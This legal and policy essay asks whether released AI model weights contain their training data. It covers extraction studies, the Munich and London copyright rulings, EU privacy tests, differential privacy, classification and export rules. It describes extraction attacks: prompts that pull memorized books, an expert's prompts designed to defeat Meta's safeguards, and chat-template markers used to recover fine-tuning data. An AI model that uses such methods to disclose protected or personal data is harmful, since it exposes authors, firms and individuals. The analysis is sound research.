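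Larger models generally memorize more. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, for example, while the 8-billion-parameter version had memorized only parts. But models of similar size can differ widely. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 49 percent of *The Alchemist* from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 6 percent from Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 percent from DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. Newer versions of Llama also tended to memorize more than older ones of similar size. Developers choose different training texts and differ in whether they remove duplicates, so finding little memorization in one model is weak evidence that another has memorized little.

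The small models favoured passages with rare words, which suggests that distinctive wording can make a text easier to memorize. But there is stronger evidence that ordinary single documents leave little trace. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Privacy*, a survey of privacy research, that when researchers test carefully, existing methods for telling whether a particular item was in a model's pre-training data do no better than guessing. They attribute this largely to developers typically using each item only once, among a vast number of others.

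A confidential page that the model saw once is therefore much harder to extract than *Harry Potter*, which appears in the data as a complete book and again in many quotations. Most likely nobody could extract the page, and the firm might not even be able to confirm that it was there. The firm would have a better chance of confirming a long document, such as a 300-page manual, than a single recipe, because weak signals from many sentences can add up to a reliable one, as Du and colleagues note.

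It can be hard to know whether a model saw a page only once, because several websites may have copied the page or the developer may have collected the same site more than once. Part of a page may also be repeated more often than the rest. If the firm puts the same heading and safety warnings on 2,000 recipes and many of those recipes leak, a model may reproduce the warnings perfectly but still get the silane content wrong.

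A released model is more likely to disclose its fine-tuning data than its pretraining data, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller and developers often go through them several times. Du and colleagues report that tests for whether a model trained on a particular item work markedly better on fine-tuning data. A developer who fine-tunes a model on a few hundred of the coatings firm's recipes and publishes the result takes a much greater risk than one who accidentally collected a single page among trillions of tokens.

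## How courts have ruled on whether protected works are contained in a model

A successful extraction shows that a model memorized a text, but a court still has to decide whether the model contains the text in the legal sense. This question first came up in copyright cases. Copyright forbids unauthorised copying, so if a model's weights contain a copy of a song, everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, even if they never prompt the model for it.

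*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) points out that copying can happen when a developer assembles the training data, in the model itself, or in the model's outputs. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI, most of them about training. Courts paid little attention to the model itself until November 2025, when judges in London and Munich ruled on it a week apart and reached opposite results.

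### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025), GEMA typed simple requests into ChatGPT, such as one for the chorus of "Atemlos", and compared the replies with the real lyrics. Some replies matched exactly and others differed slightly.

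OpenAI answered that its models don't store particular texts. It said their weights reflect patterns learned from all the training data together, and that the same prompt doesn't always get the same reply. It also argued that users are responsible for what they prompt the model to produce.

The court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It didn't know exactly what OpenAI had trained on, but it concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics, because it thought the lyrics were too long and complex for the models' output to match them by coincidence. A researcher would also have wanted controls, such as songs released after the training, but the prompts contained none of the disputed lyrics, and a model is unlikely to produce whole verses by chance.

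According to a partial translation of the judgment by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models", however memorization works in detail. This was so whether the result was called storage or, as OpenAI preferred, learned patterns, and even though the model represents text as probabilities. Under European law, a reproduction counts even if people can perceive it only with technical help, which ChatGPT provided.

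OpenAI also relied on the European exception for text and data mining, which allows copying works to analyse them automatically. The court accepted that the exception covers compiling a training collection, and that mining can include learning things like grammatical rules and common terms. But in its view, taking an entire lyric into the weights went beyond analysis and interfered with the songwriters' ability to profit from their work.

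The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs too, because the prompts were so simple. It left open whether a user who "provoked" an output might be responsible instead. It ordered OpenAI to pay damages and to stop reproducing the nine lyrics, both in its outputs and in the model, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. A company that hosts its model can comply by withdrawing it, but a developer that has published the weights can't. Lemley and Cooper consider it very difficult, perhaps impossible, to remove a work completely from even one copy of a model.

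OpenAI has appealed. When the court ruled, GEMA already had a second case before the same judges, against the AI music company Suno. That case concerned compositions rather than lyrics.

### Getty's photographs in London

Getty Images accused Stability AI of training the image generator Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures. Wilkins (2025) reports in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* that Getty had trouble proving that any of the training took place in the United Kingdom and dropped its main copyright claim before the trial ended.

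In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty kept a claim about imports. British law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy". Getty argued that the weights were such a copy because making them in the United Kingdom would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026). Other copyright owners may need the same argument when a developer trains a model in one country and publishes the weights worldwide.

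On 4 November 2025, Justice Joanna Smith ruled on Stable Diffusion that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy". She agreed that the law on infringing copies can apply to something intangible, such as weights, but held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point. She referred to *Sony v Ball*, where a memory chip had been an infringing copy only while it held the copied data. She also accepted expert evidence that Stable Diffusion learns statistical patterns and couldn't store all its training images. The image collection was about 220 terabytes, some 64,000 times the size of the 3.44-gigabyte weights.

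The difference in size proves that the model can't hold every picture, but it could still hold some. A better reason for the result was that Getty had neither alleged nor offered evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized any of its copyrighted works. Smith did accept that image models can memorize things that appear many times in their training data, such as watermarks.

Some of Stable Diffusion's images carried Getty's watermarks, and Getty won part of its trade mark claim because of them. Haviv and colleagues note that Getty got these images with prompts that imitated the grammar and structure of its real captions. So a distinctive element of Getty's pictures had survived in the weights, but not the one that mattered to the copyright claim.

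Smith allowed Getty to appeal against her ruling on the imported weights. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that her order also made clear she hadn't decided the claim Getty withdrew. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. That appeal will leave much of the law unsettled, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) indicates.

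### How far the two rulings conflict

Taylor Wessing thinks the two courts took comparable approaches but had different evidence before them. I think that is mostly right. GEMA had nine lyrics and outputs that matched them, while Getty couldn't match a single photograph. With evidence like Getty's, GEMA would probably have lost in Munich.

The courts still disagree. Smith contrasted learned patterns with stored copies and described the weights as purely a product of patterns. OpenAI drew nearly the same contrast in Munich, but the court there called it irrelevant. If someone showed a British judge a model that recites "Atemlos" on request, the judge would have to decide whether patterns that reliably produce a lyric are a stored copy of it, which Smith didn't have to decide.

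The statutes also differ, though probably less than one would expect from the rulings. British law defines copying to include storing a work in any medium by electronic means. The European directive covers direct or indirect reproduction "by any means and in any form", which made it easier for the Munich court to treat the lyrics as copied without explaining how the model contained them.

### No American ruling yet

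Lemley and Cooper report that no American court has decided whether a model contains copies of its training data. Some plaintiffs argued more broadly that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on, as a film may be of a novel. In 2023, a judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* called this argument "nonsensical." American courts require a derivative work to be substantially similar to the original, and a file of weights isn't similar to a novel.

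In June 2025, the court in the same case ruled on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unauthorised copying. The authors' expert had tried to make Meta's Llama models reproduce their books, using prompts designed to defeat Meta's safeguards. No model reproduced more than fifty words and punctuation marks. The judge used this result to assess whether Llama harmed the market for the books, not to decide what the weights contained.

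But Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books and found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. A court can easily underestimate how much of a work a model contains if the expert tests for it with only one method.

According to Lemley and Cooper, the US Copyright Office said in its 2025 report on AI training that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything contained in them is also a fixed copy. They object that the Office cited no case for this. Even if the Office is right, its reasoning doesn't settle when a work is "contained" in the weights, which was the disputed point in both the London and Munich cases. Lemley has represented AI companies in several copyright cases, including Meta in *Kadrey*, though he had no such clients when the article appeared.

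### An adviser's opinion in Luxembourg

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for all member states. In its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian publisher of news websites objects to Google's Gemini chatbot using its articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026.

In *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), the Advocate General advised the Court not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training. He saw no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also thought that training a model isn't an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. He added that the text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train on protected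 works.

Szpunar also considered "the trained model in itself", but only in the part of his opinion he treated as hypothetical. He warns in the introduction to the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. The judges don't have to follow any of his advice.

If they do follow it, the Munich dispute may stay unresolved for longer than the Munich court expected. The court declined to refer its own case to Luxembourg, partly because the law seemed clear, and pointed to *Like Company* as the case that would clarify the same questions. A general permission to train wouldn't necessarily help OpenAI, because the Munich court accepted that the exception covers part of the process and still found OpenAI liable for the lyrics left in the model.

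### Whether a text that needs a prompt is a copy

In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue for treating weights as copies. They say extraction reveals memorization rather than causing it, because a suitable prompt brings out text that training had already put in the weights. They answer OpenAI's point that outputs vary by comparing a model to a "probabilistic jukebox", which still contains a record even if it plays that record only occasionally.

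This argument needs a limit, since a model has some tiny chance of producing any given text, including books it was not trained on. Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore require the chance to be too high for coincidence. They also require that the model can produce a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the work.

Haviv and colleagues accept that weights carry information about the training data but deny that this makes them a copy. They argue that courts dealing with earlier technology cared whether people could retrieve the work. A PDF file is a copy of a book because ordinary software opens it. An encrypted PDF contains the same information but arguably isn't a copy if nobody has the key. They think extraction is more like recovering a deleted file with special tools and prior knowledge than like opening a PDF. For example, researchers extracted passages of *The Great Gatsby* from a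 model by prompting it with other passages from the book.

They also compare extraction to studies that reconstruct what a person is looking at from a brain scan. The scan carries information about the picture, but nobody concludes that the brain contains a copy. Lemley and Cooper reply that those studies need a second system to turn the scan into a picture, whereas a language model generates the memorized text on its own. They add that the prompt only affects whether the model outputs text it already contains.

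That is a good answer to the brain comparison but not to the encrypted file comparison, because an encrypted file also contains the text. I think the encrypted file is the better comparison, and that the answer differs between works. With "Atemlos", the key was the song's title. With *Harry Potter*, it was the first few words of the book and a short program. Anyone can find these, so in those cases the model is close to an ordinary PDF. If a model produces the coating recipe only for someone who types in half the page, it is more like an encrypted file whose key only a few people have.

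Other critics would reject the Munich ruling even if extraction were easy. Haviv and colleagues cite the legal scholar Oren Bracha, who argues that copyright protects expression, not the physical encoding of a work in a model. Atilla-Aydın (2025), in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" and undermined the mining exception by treating incidental memorization as infringement. This objection has some force, because developers can't fully control what a model memorizes, and permission to train is much less useful if a few memorized songs make the resulting model unlawful. However, the European directive defines mining as analysis that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations, which doesn't require a model to be able to reproduce a whole chorus.

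### Ease of extraction as the test for a copy

Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to seek a middle position, finding that a model contains a copy only where the work is easy to extract. The wording of the statute is little help. Under a literal reading, a work is fixed only when the author has authorised the fixing, so an infringing copy could never exist, and courts have ignored that reading.

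Lemley and Cooper compare models to other software. Someone could use Microsoft Word to produce all seven *Harry Potter* novels, but only by typing them in, so the novels aren't in Word. The video game *No Man's Sky* generates a planet when a player arrives there. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably say that the planet wasn't in the game beforehand, even though the game contained everything needed to make it.

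By this reasoning, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel, because a short prompt produces the whole book every time. It probably doesn't contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, which nobody has extracted from it. Lemley and Cooper find it harder to classify works that appear in the output only once in hundreds or thousands of tries. They tentatively conclude that the model holds ingredients for such a work, not a copy.

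This last category is unstable, as they partly acknowledge. A passage that random sampling produces only once in a thousand tries may appear every time when a program searches for the most probable continuation. A better search program could therefore turn "ingredients" into a "copy" without any change to the weights. That would be strange in copyright law, where the question is normally what an object contains, but unremarkable in trade secret law, where protection has always depended partly on the tools available to competitors.

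The middle way would still leave developers of open models with more legal risk than companies that keep their weights private, because anyone who copied the weights would also copy every work they contained. Lemley and Cooper think this follows from a strict reading of the law but makes little sense as policy. They suggest that developers might avoid liability if a court extended the rule that trivial copying isn't infringement to copies that are very hard to get out of a model, or if it decided that the copy in the model is fair use.

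### What carries over to secrecy

The coatings firm would get little from copyright even if it proved that a model had memorized its page. American copyright doesn't protect a procedure or process, so the firm could claim infringement of its sentences but not of the 3.2 percent silane figure. Haviv and colleagues explain that a mostly factual or functional document is protected only against nearly identical copying.

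Szpunar makes a similar distinction when he discusses chatbot answers. Gemini can retrieve a news article from the web to answer a question. He thinks the answer may infringe the publisher's right if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needs the original. An answer that relates only the facts doesn't infringe, as long as the chatbot obtained the article lawfully. The facts in the recipe are the secret, so a model could reveal them without copying anything that copyright protects.

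A model might also infringe copyright without disclosing a trade secret. Suppose the weights contain the entire page, but the model produces it only in response to a long prompt that nobody outside the firm could guess. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the weights might be a copy of the page, and a copy can infringe even if nobody ever sees it. The recipe would remain secret because competitors still couldn't get it, just as the contents of an encrypted file stay secret while nobody can find the key. A later extraction method could end the secrecy, but any copying took place when the developer trained the model.

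The methods of proof carry over better than the definition of a copy. The Munich court didn't need to know which weights held the lyrics or how, and the coatings firm shouldn't need to show that either. It could give a court its prompts and the model's replies. Replies to simple prompts would be especially useful because they would show both that the model had the recipe and that outsiders could get it. The London ruling suggests that general evidence about how models memorize won't be enough unless the firm can connect it to its own page.

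In a copyright case, the owner can prompt the model with part of the work, because the question is whether the model contains the rest. To show that its secret had been disclosed, however, the firm would have to prompt the model with something its competitors also know, such as the name of the paint, much as GEMA used the titles of the songs.

A defence to copying is also not necessarily a defence to disclosure. The European text and data mining exception limits copyright and related rights in works that the developer could lawfully access, but it doesn't release anyone from a promise of secrecy. A developer that received a recipe in confidence could therefore win the copyright argument and still be liable for publishing the model.

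## Rules on releasing models trained on personal, classified or export-controlled data

Before a court has ruled on what a model contains, privacy regulators, hospital research centres and government agencies may have to decide whether a model trained on protected data can leave its owner's control. They use different thresholds, partly because they worry about different harms. The firm loses sales if a competitor gets the coating recipe, but the same page might also include the home phone number of the chemist who wrote it, and her privacy would suffer if strangers extracted the number.

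### When a model counts as personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes public information, so the chemist's number is personal data even if it is in the phone book. The regulation doesn't cover anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to argue that their weights are anonymous. If the weights aren't anonymous, the developer may still be able to publish them, but it needs a legal ground.

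*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, issued in December 2024 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the GDPR consistently applied across Europe, sets a test for when a model trained on personal data is anonymous. There must be an "insignificant" likelihood that someone extracts a person's data directly from the model or gets it by querying the model, intentionally or not. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time, available technology and any extra information people could obtain.

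These are much the same factors as in the trade secret test, but the threshold is far stricter for the developer. A recipe can remain secret even if a determined competitor could extract it in a year, whereas a model is anonymous only if nobody has a realistic chance of getting the chemist's number. The test also applies to every person in the training data, so it isn't enough that the model memorized very little on average.

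The EDPB expects regulators to distinguish between a model that only employees can use and one that anyone can download, because an unknown number of people could try to extract personal data from a public model, using unknown methods. It also wants them to consider direct access to the model, so training a model to refuse questions about private individuals isn't enough on its own. Passing a test against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

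If a regulator can't confirm from the developer's documents that the developer's measures were effective, it can find that the developer has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance. But in a trade secret case, the coatings firm would have to prove that its recipe had leaked.

Some models can never count as free of personal data. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a model on recordings of one person to imitate that person's voice, the model necessarily contains information about them.

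### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) reached the opposite conclusion. The discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data. It points out that a name such as "Mia Müller" reaches the model as the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The commissioner considered the learned links between these tokens a pattern in language rather than information about Mia Müller. An IP address is different because its function is to point to a particular device and, through it, to a person.

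As a result, people could demand to see what a chatbot said about them or have it corrected, but they had no rights over the model itself. A company could also lawfully use a model that someone else had trained unlawfully.

The HmbBfDI also thought that extraction attacks took more expertise and time than ordinary users have, and that an attacker needed the original training data to tell extracted data from text the model had made up. Some attacks might also be illegal, and under EU case law, a person isn't identifiable if the only ways to identify them are illegal or would take disproportionate effort.

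The argument about tokens would apply equally to an ordinary text file, which stores "Mia Müller" as a series of numbers, one for each letter, yet clearly contains her name. The paper rejects the comparison with encryption because no key can restore all the training data, but a stranger doesn't need to restore all of it to find one phone number. The argument about effort is better, but the effort needed varies by model, so it can't show that models in general contain no personal data. A 100-line program has since recovered almost all of *Harry Potter* from Llama. Someone who extracts a phone number can also check it by calling, whereas the engineer who extracts a paint recipe may have no way to check it.

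The commissioner may have given up this view. In May 2025 he spoke at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta's plan to train its models on Facebook and Instagram posts. In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Paulina Jo Pesch reports that two people who attended told her he abandoned the view there. One of them was involved on the side suing Meta, and the official minutes don't record what he said. Five days later his office, the HmbBfDI, wrote in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training data is "irrevocably incorporated" into AI models. This fits a change of mind but doesn't prove one, because the office was explaining that nobody can remove the data's influence from a model, and a text can influence the weights without being recoverable from them.

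Germany's federal data protection commissioner, BfDI (2025), opened a consultation in July 2025, stating that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim. In her response, *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025), Pesch points out that the law treats data as either personal or anonymous, while the difficulty of identifying someone is a matter of degree. She accepts that a model could count as anonymous even if some personal data is extractable, as long as identification isn't reasonably likely. But she thinks publicly available general-purpose models can't meet that condition, because researchers keep trying to extract personal data from them and succeeding. A question beginning "Who is" may be enough to extract personal data from a chatbot.

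Questions like that work best for well-known people, so we learn little about the chemist from them. But under the EDPB's test, the model isn't anonymous just because most of the people in its training data are hard to find.

### Whose abilities count

A hospital can identify its own patients from records that don't identify them to anyone else. The EU's Court of Justice considered this kind of difference between data holders in *EDPS v SRB*. After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board, the EU body handling the failure, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so Deloitte couldn't tell who had written them without additional information. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data.

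The Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for everyone (CJEU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept*, 2025). Comments may be personal data for a body that can match them to names but anonymous for a recipient that can't. The Single Resolution Board still had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty arose when the Board collected the comments and knew who had written them.

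A developer might use the first part of the ruling to argue that its weights are anonymous for the companies that download them. The developer has the training data and knows what to look for, while a small firm running the model as a customer service assistant has neither advantage. The argument might work for a model that goes to one trusted customer, but it is much less convincing for open weights, because the developer intends everyone to have them.

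The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for public consultation in July, cites an earlier case about a press release. The Court assessed whether a person was identifiable from the viewpoint of investigative journalists, since the release was meant for them. People who research extraction are similarly among the expected recipients of published weights. The draft also takes into account help that a recipient could easily hire. If someone is reasonably likely to pass data to a third party who may be able to identify people, the data is personal for the sender too.

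Under the draft, it would also not be enough that nobody has a reason to look for the data or that the licence forbids extraction, though both arguments have some force in trade secret law. A competitor's ignorance that a model contains the recipe may help to keep it secret, but the EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motivation, which is hard to prove and can change. The EDPB also doesn't treat a ban in a contract as equivalent to a ban in law, and says that contract terms should only supplement technical measures.

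The definition of personal data may yet change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, that data should not necessarily count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify an individual. The member states announced their position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position, but Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers drafting it, also opposes a change, according to Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026). The amendment therefore looks unlikely to pass in its original form.

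### Checking a model before it leaves a research centre

British researchers who study health records often work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system that lets them analyse the records but not take them away. Staff check everything a researcher wants to export. They have long checked tables, where the main danger is a cell that describes only a few patients, but they can't inspect a trained model in the same way.

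GRAIMATTER, a project led from the University of Dundee, published recommendations on this problem in 2022. Its researchers also helped develop software that tests models for leaks. SACRO, a project that followed in 2023, made such tests part of a wider semi-automated system for checking research outputs. The software reports the risks, and a member of staff decides whether to release the output.

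The type of model matters first, because some types contain patient records by design. A nearest-neighbour model predicts what will happen to a new patient by finding the most similar patients in its training data. The model file therefore has to include the training records, and anyone who opens it can read them. A support vector machine, another common type, keeps some training records for a similar reason.

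Other models become risky only with certain settings. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 60 and whether they smoke. If one branch ends with a single patient, the tree in effect records that patient's outcome. The software can require a minimum number of patients at the end of every branch and alert staff if the researcher has changed that minimum.

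Staff can then test the finished model by attacking it. In a membership test, a second program uses the model's predictions to try to tell patients in the training data from similar patients outside it. The predictions are often more confident for patients in the training data. The model passes this test if the program does little better than guessing. In another test, the program gets a patient's record with one field missing and uses the model to try to fill it in.

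A successful membership test is the lowest of the four levels of recoverability, but it can be a full disclosure when the data is about people. If a model was trained only on the records of an HIV clinic, anyone who confirms that a particular man was in the training data learns his diagnosis. The same test can reveal much less about a paint recipe.

The tests are deliberately pessimistic. Staff have the whole training set, which an outsider wouldn't, so they may reject a model that no outsider could attack successfully. That is a sensible error with health records, especially since the centre can keep the model inside and let outsiders query it. The software is better suited to models that predict an outcome from a table of patients than to large language models.

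### What differential privacy promises

Training a model with differential privacy gives developers a guarantee that doesn't depend on testing. The training program limits how far each example can move the weights and then adds random noise, which hides the effect of any single example.

The definition compares two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one of them contains an extra example. *M* is the training procedure, and *S* is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would reveal the recipe. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

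Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The same must hold with *D* and *D′* swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one example can change the probability of any result. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails. Smaller values of both give stronger protection.

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model, and published the weights in September 2025. Its guarantee treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one example, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most about 1 in 9 billion. Since *e*<sup>2</sup> is about 7.4, training on a sequence can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, leaving aside δ.

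Suppose one sequence of such a model's training data contained the coating recipe, and an engineer plans a long search of the weights for it. If her chance of finding the recipe would be one in a million if the model had not been trained on the page, training on it can raise her chance to at most about 7.4 in a million. This limit holds however many prompts she tries and whatever extraction methods people invent later, because the guarantee covers the weights and anything computed from them. It also holds for the former supplier who has half the page, although she might guess some of the rest without the model.

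The guarantee also limits how confidently someone can confirm that the page was in the training data, though this limit is weaker. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it was can become at most about 88 percent sure by studying the weights.

Differential privacy doesn't protect information that appears in many sequences. If the page is in five of them, ε for all five together is 10, and the factor rises from 7.4 to about 22,000. A 300-page manual would fill more than a hundred sequences, so the guarantee for the whole manual would be practically worthless. Google explains that VaultGemma essentially doesn't know a fact that occurs in only one sequence but can generally supply one that occurs in many.

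The gap matters for personal data too, because VaultGemma's guarantee covers individual sequences rather than the people the law protects. If the chemist's number is on forty web pages, the model may learn it despite the guarantee. The EDPB names differential privacy as a technique that regulators should look for, but it doesn't treat any single measure as conclusive.

Differential privacy also doesn't prevent harm from the general patterns a model learns. Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth's textbook *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* gives the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then charge a smoker more, whether or not he took part in the study. Similarly, if a hundred published papers recommend adding silane to marine paint, a differentially private model may recommend it too, and the firm loses some of its advantage even though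 its own page had almost no effect on the model.

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy and detected no memorization when it prompted the model with the first fifty tokens of passages from its training data. But this protection lowered the model's performance to about the level of ordinary models of similar size from some five years earlier.

### Government secrets and facts that become secret together

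Executive Order 13526 (2009) sets out how the US government classifies information. Anyone who restates classified information or puts it into a new form must carry over its classification. Training arguably puts information into a new form, so an official could treat a model as classified at the highest level of any document it was trained on.

Classifying a model based only on its training data requires no extraction tests. This approach makes sense for an agency that can keep the model on a secure network and can't risk being wrong. But it would classify a model even if nobody could ever recover any of that data from it, and it gives an agency no way to show that a model is safe to release.

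The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that none of the items reveals separately. The connection must also meet the ordinary standards for classification, which include expected damage to national security. Suppose the coatings firm supplies naval shipyards. One delivery note reveals that a yard ordered 400 litres of paint, but five years of notes from every yard might reveal when each submarine will be out of the water.

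Compilation is a particular problem for language models because they can combine information from many documents. A model trained on all the delivery notes might answer a question about the submarine schedule even though no single note contains the answer. A test for passages copied from the notes would miss this. An official would have to ask the model about the schedule and compare its answers with the real one, which requires already knowing which connection is sensitive.

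The order covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it. A company that trains on public web pages is therefore not normally subject to it, but a contractor working with government documents is. Unlike a trade secret, classified information doesn't automatically lose its status when somebody leaks it, even if it ends up on thousands of websites.

The White House's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI warned that AI systems may reveal aspects of their training data, and that a system trained on classified or controlled information could spill it onto networks where it isn't allowed. It didn't set a threshold for deciding when such a system is safe to move, and no US agency appears to have published one since. Agencies may have internal or classified rules, but a contractor or developer can't tell from public documents how little a model must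 reveal before officials will treat it as unclassified.

### Export rules and information that is already public

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations restrict the export of "technology", which broadly means information needed to develop, produce or use controlled goods. If the coatings firm also made a paint that absorbs radar, the paint's recipe might well be controlled. The regulations don't cover most unclassified technology that is already published, which means available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on a website that anyone can visit counts as publishing it.

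Under this rule, nobody has to measure what a model memorized if every controlled fact in its training data was already public. A model trained on an unpublished recipe is a harder case. Under the regulations, letting a foreigner inspect an item releases technology only if the inspection reveals it. By that reasoning, publishing weights would release the radar paint recipe if people could extract it from them, but not merely because it was in the training data. The department doesn't seem to have said publicly whether it reads the rule this way for models.

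US authorities haven't always accepted that publishing information frees it from controls, as a developer might argue about the data in posted weights. The State Department, which controls military technology under separate regulations, has maintained that people need permission before they make controlled technical data public. Since 2020, the Commerce Department has kept control over certain computer files that let a machine produce the main part of a gun, even when somebody posts them online. A machine can carry out the instructions in those files without anyone reading them, so officials evidently don't think that being hard to read makes a file harmless.

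The department has also tried to control weights directly. A rule it issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, which it defined mainly by the amount of computation used in training. The rule exempted published weights and applied regardless of what data the models had been trained on. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

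China's draft list of October 2026 treats public information similarly. It would place export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the list exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and that exports of open-source technology would get simplified licensing. The licensing provision suggests that a company may still need a licence to publish a new model if it contains listed technology that isn't public yet.

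### The same model under different thresholds

| Rule | What decides whether the model may go | Does the rule still apply once the information is public? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret law | Whether people in the trade could readily get the information | No |
| EU data protection | Whether anyone has a realistic chance of getting a person's data | Yes |
| Research centres | Whether known attacks succeed | Yes, if it identifies patients |
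| US classification | Whether classified information went in, or a secret connection comes out | Yes, until an official declassifies it |
| US export rules | Whether the information is published | Mostly no |

Because of these differences, one model can comply with some rules and break others. Suppose a model reproduces a page that has been on a public website for years. If the page is a paint recipe, there is probably no trade secret left to disclose and nothing for export officials to control. But a leaked military document would still be classified, and a list of patients would still be personal data.

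The thresholds also differ in who bears the risk of uncertainty. A research centre that can't tell whether a model is safe doesn't release it, and an EU regulator can hold the uncertainty against the developer. In a trade secret case, the firm loses if it can't show that anyone could get its recipe from the weights.

Thresholds based on what an attacker could do are also difficult to apply to open weights, because a model that passes at release can fail later. The EDPB notes in its draft that identifying people usually becomes easier over time, and that data that was once anonymous can become personal again. Since nobody can recall published weights, every company still running them may then be processing personal data, even if it checked carefully when it downloaded the model.

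## What a release does to the developer's trade secrets and to other people's

Developers often publish weights to attract users while keeping the training data from competitors. The most valuable part of that data can be small. After training a model to continue text, using trillions of tokens, the developer fine-tunes it on perhaps a million chosen examples that teach it to follow instructions, solve equations or refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have found two ways to extract useful substitutes for these examples from the weights.

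### Recovering the fine-tuning data

During fine-tuning, the developer adds special markers to each example to show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. These markers usually don't occur in the earlier training text, so the model links them closely to the fine-tuning data. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave models little more than the marker that opens a user's turn. The models then wrote a question a user might ask and answered it.

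The researchers tried this on OLMo 2 13B because its developer has published the fine-tuning data, which includes 939,000 questions with answers. They generated a million samples and looked for the closest training example to each. They found almost no matches when they compared spelling. For example, one generated question and a training example both asked for the value of 12<sup>3</sup> × 6<sup>4</sup> ÷ 432, but four of the five answer options were different. The pair scored 0.70 for spelling, below the 0.9 needed for a match, but 0.99 when a second model compared their meanings. Based on meaning, the researchers estimate that they recovered at least ten times as much as the spelling comparison suggested.

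Some of these matches may be good guesses rather than memorized examples, but that wouldn't matter to a competitor if they work equally well for training. To test this, Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B twice, once on the original examples and once on about 930,000 extracted ones. The model trained on extracted examples did better on primary-school arithmetic (78 percent against 74) and worse on harder maths (17 against 21). It fell well behind only on following precise instructions (50 against 66).

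The researchers got a similar result for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards the right answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on 57,000 maths problems, extracted a new set of 57,000 problems from it, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on those. The copy performed about as well as the first trained model on four maths tests.

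A company that spends a year assembling such a set and then publishes the weights may therefore give competitors most of the set's benefit. The competitors would be studying a product they obtained lawfully, so they wouldn't be stealing anything. The method also works better on open weights than on a hosted model, because a host normally inserts the markers itself and doesn't let users insert them.

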